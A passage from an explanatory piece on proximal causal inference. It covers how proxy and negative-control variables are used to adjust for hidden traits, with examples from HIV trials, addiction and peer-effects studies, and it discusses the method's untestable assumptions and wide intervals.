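*Proximal Learning for Trials With External Controls* (2026) found a similar contrast in real data on HIV prevention, using people from another study as the comparison group. Ordinary adjustment gave an estimate of 3.0 infections per 100 person-years, or 2.9 with the proxies included as ordinary traits. The proximal estimates ranged from 4.3 to 5.5, with wider confidence intervals.

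Weak proxies make those intervals very wide. With 400 fantasy football players and 400 others, the 8-point difference in broken bones could be anywhere from about 2 to 14 points. Even if every other figure were exact, the estimate could then range from below zero to 43%.

The conditions are also hard to check. Miao and colleagues note that researchers can use the data to check whether the two proxies are related, but Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can test whether each proxy is related to the other variables only through the hidden trait. For example, fantasy football may teach people to enjoy gambling. *A regression-based approach for bidirectional proximal causal inference* (2025) describes a study of social policy that used the generosity of welfare payments and the number of prisoners as proxies for hidden social conditions. That works only if welfare payments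 do not themselves affect the number of prisoners.

The first condition fails if the hidden trait is susceptibility itself and everyone has been exposed to the influence, because then no uninfluenced person is susceptible. Comparing manipulated people with unexposed people avoids this problem, provided that susceptible people who were exposed would otherwise have had the same values as susceptible people who weren't.

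The approach suits addiction best, since long-running studies of children record many possible proxies before any of them uses a drug. Someone who took up an AI companion at forty may have left suitable records too. Records of recruits to violent movements are scarcer, but *Identification and Estimation of Causal Peer Effects Using Double Negative Controls* (2021) adapts the method to influence between friends who were already alike. A related paper, *Regression-based Negative Control of Homophily in Dyadic Peer Effect Analysis* (2020), uses a single negative control exposure for pairs of friends. It notes that a negative control must be related to the hidden trait that brings friends together, whereas an instrument must be unrelated to it.

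A researcher who suspects several hidden traits needs more proxies, or proxies with more categories, and each addition could violate the method's assumptions. In some of Penning de Vries and Groenwold's simulations, a proximal estimate made when the assumptions were violated was considerably further from the truth than one that ignored hidden traits. They suggest that relying on weaker conditions that are easier to check may sometimes be better, even if the result is only a range. *Partial Identification of Causal Effects Using Proxy Variables* (2023) shows how to calculate such a range when the proxies may not capture all the variation in the hidden trait.
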